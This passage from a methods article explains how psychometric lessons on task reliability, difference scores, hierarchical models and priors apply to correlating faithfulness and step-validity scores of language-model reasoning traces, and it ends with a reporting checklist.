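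Noise was an obvious possible explanation. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart. The reliability of the slowdown was 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop task but only 0.40 and 0.57 for the flanker task. They argue that the effects in such tasks replicate easily because everyone shows them to a similar degree, and that the tasks rank people poorly because this leaves little variation between people to measure.

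Subtracting one measurement from another can also make scores less reliable. In the first group, response times in the flanker task had reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.74, but the slowdown, the difference between two of these times, had a reliability of 0.40. Subtracting removes much of the variation between people but keeps the noise from both measurements. Many faithfulness scores are also differences, between the probability of an answer before and after an edit to the trace. If an edit lowered the probability by about the same amount for every trace, that would be good evidence that the model uses its traces, but the scores would hardly help to rank the traces.

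In *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* (2019), Rouder and Haaf analysed the data from Hedge and colleagues with a hierarchical (mixed) model of individual trials. The ordinary correlation between sessions was 0.10 with one block of Stroop trials from each session, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.36. It was 0.55 with all the trials, well outside that interval. The hierarchical model estimated 0.31 from the single blocks, with a much wider interval of −0.32 to 0.82, and 0.72 from all the trials.

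Rouder and Haaf then estimated the correlation between the Stroop and flanker tasks at −0.06. The data supported a model with no correlation over one with a perfect correlation and one that left the value open. In these data, at least, the weak correlation seemed to be real. Hedge and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.14, or 0.25 after correction for attenuation, which is also far below what a single shared ability would produce.

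Four years later, Rouder and colleagues were much less optimistic about typical studies. In 24 data sets, the standard deviation of the noise in a single trial was typically about eight times that of the true differences between people. If L is the number of trials per condition and γ is the ratio of true differences to noise, here 1/8, then

r<sub>observed</sub> / r<sub>true</sub> = L / (L + 2/γ²)

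With 100 trials per condition, the observed correlation is 0.44 times the true one. In simulations of such studies with 200 people and a true correlation of 0.2, the hierarchical model's estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. Their typical error was 0.17, no better than with Spearman's correction. With six tasks, the model's typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.59 for Spearman's correction.

They conclude that psychologists cannot yet tell whether the weak correlations between such tasks come from noise. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, which came from more than 400 trials per condition. A hierarchical model can't supply information that the trials don't contain. Its main advantage is showing how much is missing, although its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 89% of the simulations. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual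 differences in perception and cognition*, also stress that uncertainty should reflect both the number of people and the number of trials.

Better tasks may help more than better statistics. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. A study of traces could take a similar approach by piloting several edits and sets of questions, then keeping those for which scores vary most between traces relative to the noise in the scores.

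Reasoning scores may be easier to work with than response times. In the worked example, the noise in one trace is 0.9 times as large as the true differences between questions within a model, compared with eight times for response times. But the 0.9 figure comes from invented shares. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, a commentary on the work of Rouder and Haaf, points out that reliability isn't a property of a task, so a team has to measure it on its own models and questions.

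### How many models are enough

Rouder and colleagues warn that too few trials bias a correlation toward zero, while too few people make it imprecise, so a study with many people and few trials produces "high confidence in a wrong answer". Studies of language models often have the opposite problem, because a team can easily generate enough traces to remove most of the noise but has few models to compare.

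With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. More traces would hardly narrow it, because the averages already have a reliability of 0.99. Narrowing it to about 0.2 on either side would take about 55 independent models. A correlation of 0.5 across 200 questions within one model has an interval of 0.39 to 0.60. Noise is therefore usually what limits claims about questions, whereas claims about models are limited by the number and spread of the models.

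Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) faced this limit in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, which measured agreement between judge models and human experts. They averaged scores over 1,000 conversations, but only nine models had written the responses. When they resampled the models, the intervals for the agreement coefficients were between 0.142 and 0.790 wide. The widest barely narrows down a coefficient that normally lies between 0 and 1.

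Similarities between related models add to the uncertainty. *AI Cartography* (2026) analysed scores from a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 models. The model's architecture and the person or group that contributed it together accounted for 13% to 14% of the variance, or roughly a quarter of what remained after differences between benchmarks. By the earlier formula for model families, 20 models in ten pairs, with a resemblance of 0.8 on both scores, provide about as much information as 12 independent models. The interval for a correlation of 0.5 would then include zero. A term for the developer or base model can account for the resemblance, but estimating it requires many families.

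The team should also choose models that cover the range it wants to describe. Picking only very weak and very strong models would exaggerate the correlation in the wider group. Publishing the standard deviation of the models' averages lets readers adjust for the range.

### Weak points of the mixed model

Right-or-wrong scores don't fit the normal distributions in the equation. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of correct and incorrect answers with an ordinary linear analysis, which is fine for describing where the variance lies. But the noise in such a score depends on its average. At a success rate of 50% the variance of one answer is 0.25, and at 99% it is about 0.01. A link function deals with this by modelling a transformed probability. The most common one is the log-odds:

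ln(P<sub>mi</sub> / (1 − P<sub>mi</sub>)) = μ + M<sub>m</sub> + I<sub>i</sub> + C<sub>mi</sub>

where P<sub>mi</sub> is the chance that model m answers question i correctly. Variance shares on this scale differ from those of the raw scores, so a report must name the scale. The equation also has no term for single traces. To estimate ρ<sub>T</sub> with a right-or-wrong score, the team would have to assume a hidden continuous score behind each answer, as the tetrachoric correlation does. And the link can't restore information lost at the ceiling. A model that solves a question 90% of the time will get all eight attempts right 43% of the time, and will then look the same as one that never fails.

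With few models, the result can depend on the prior, the distribution that a Bayesian analysis assumes before using the data. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* (Yang and Rouder, 2026) compared three common priors for sets of correlations. With the inverse Wishart prior, assuming too little variance inflated the correlations, and assuming too much shrank them. The scaled inverse Wishart had the same problem to a lesser degree. The LKJ prior was largely unaffected but could take orders of magnitude longer to compute. Since ρ<sub>M</sub> rests on only 20 pairs of values, the team should fit the model with at least two priors. If the estimates differ much, the data are not sufficient to settle the question.

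The hardest problem is using the same judge to score both step validity and faithfulness. Hardy and Kim found that a language model's ratings of different aspects of teaching correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' ratings did. If the judge had the same tendency, its errors would violate the equation's assumption of independence. Using different judges or methods for the two properties avoids part of this problem, but any biases that the judges share would remain.

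A judge may also favour one model's style, which averaging doesn't correct, so the equation needs an extra term for each combination of judge and model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio that can be adapted to this problem:

judge-by-model variance / (judge-by-model variance + model variance)

A value near 1 means the ranking of the models depends mostly on who judges them. Two judges are enough to detect this dependence but too few to estimate it well.

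### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports a correlation between two reasoning scores should state:

- the unit that the claim is about, and how many independent units the study has;
- which settings are fixed, and which differences count as error;
- the number of traces per question and of scorings per trace;
- how the researchers chose the models and questions, the spread of each score, and what any filter removed;
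- the reliability of each score, for the same units and number of repeats as the correlation;
- whether the two scores share traces, judges or prompts;
- the correlation at each level, with and without correction, and an interval that allows for the choice of units;
- the link function and priors, and the result with a different prior;
- where to find the individual scores, labelled by model, question, trace and judge.
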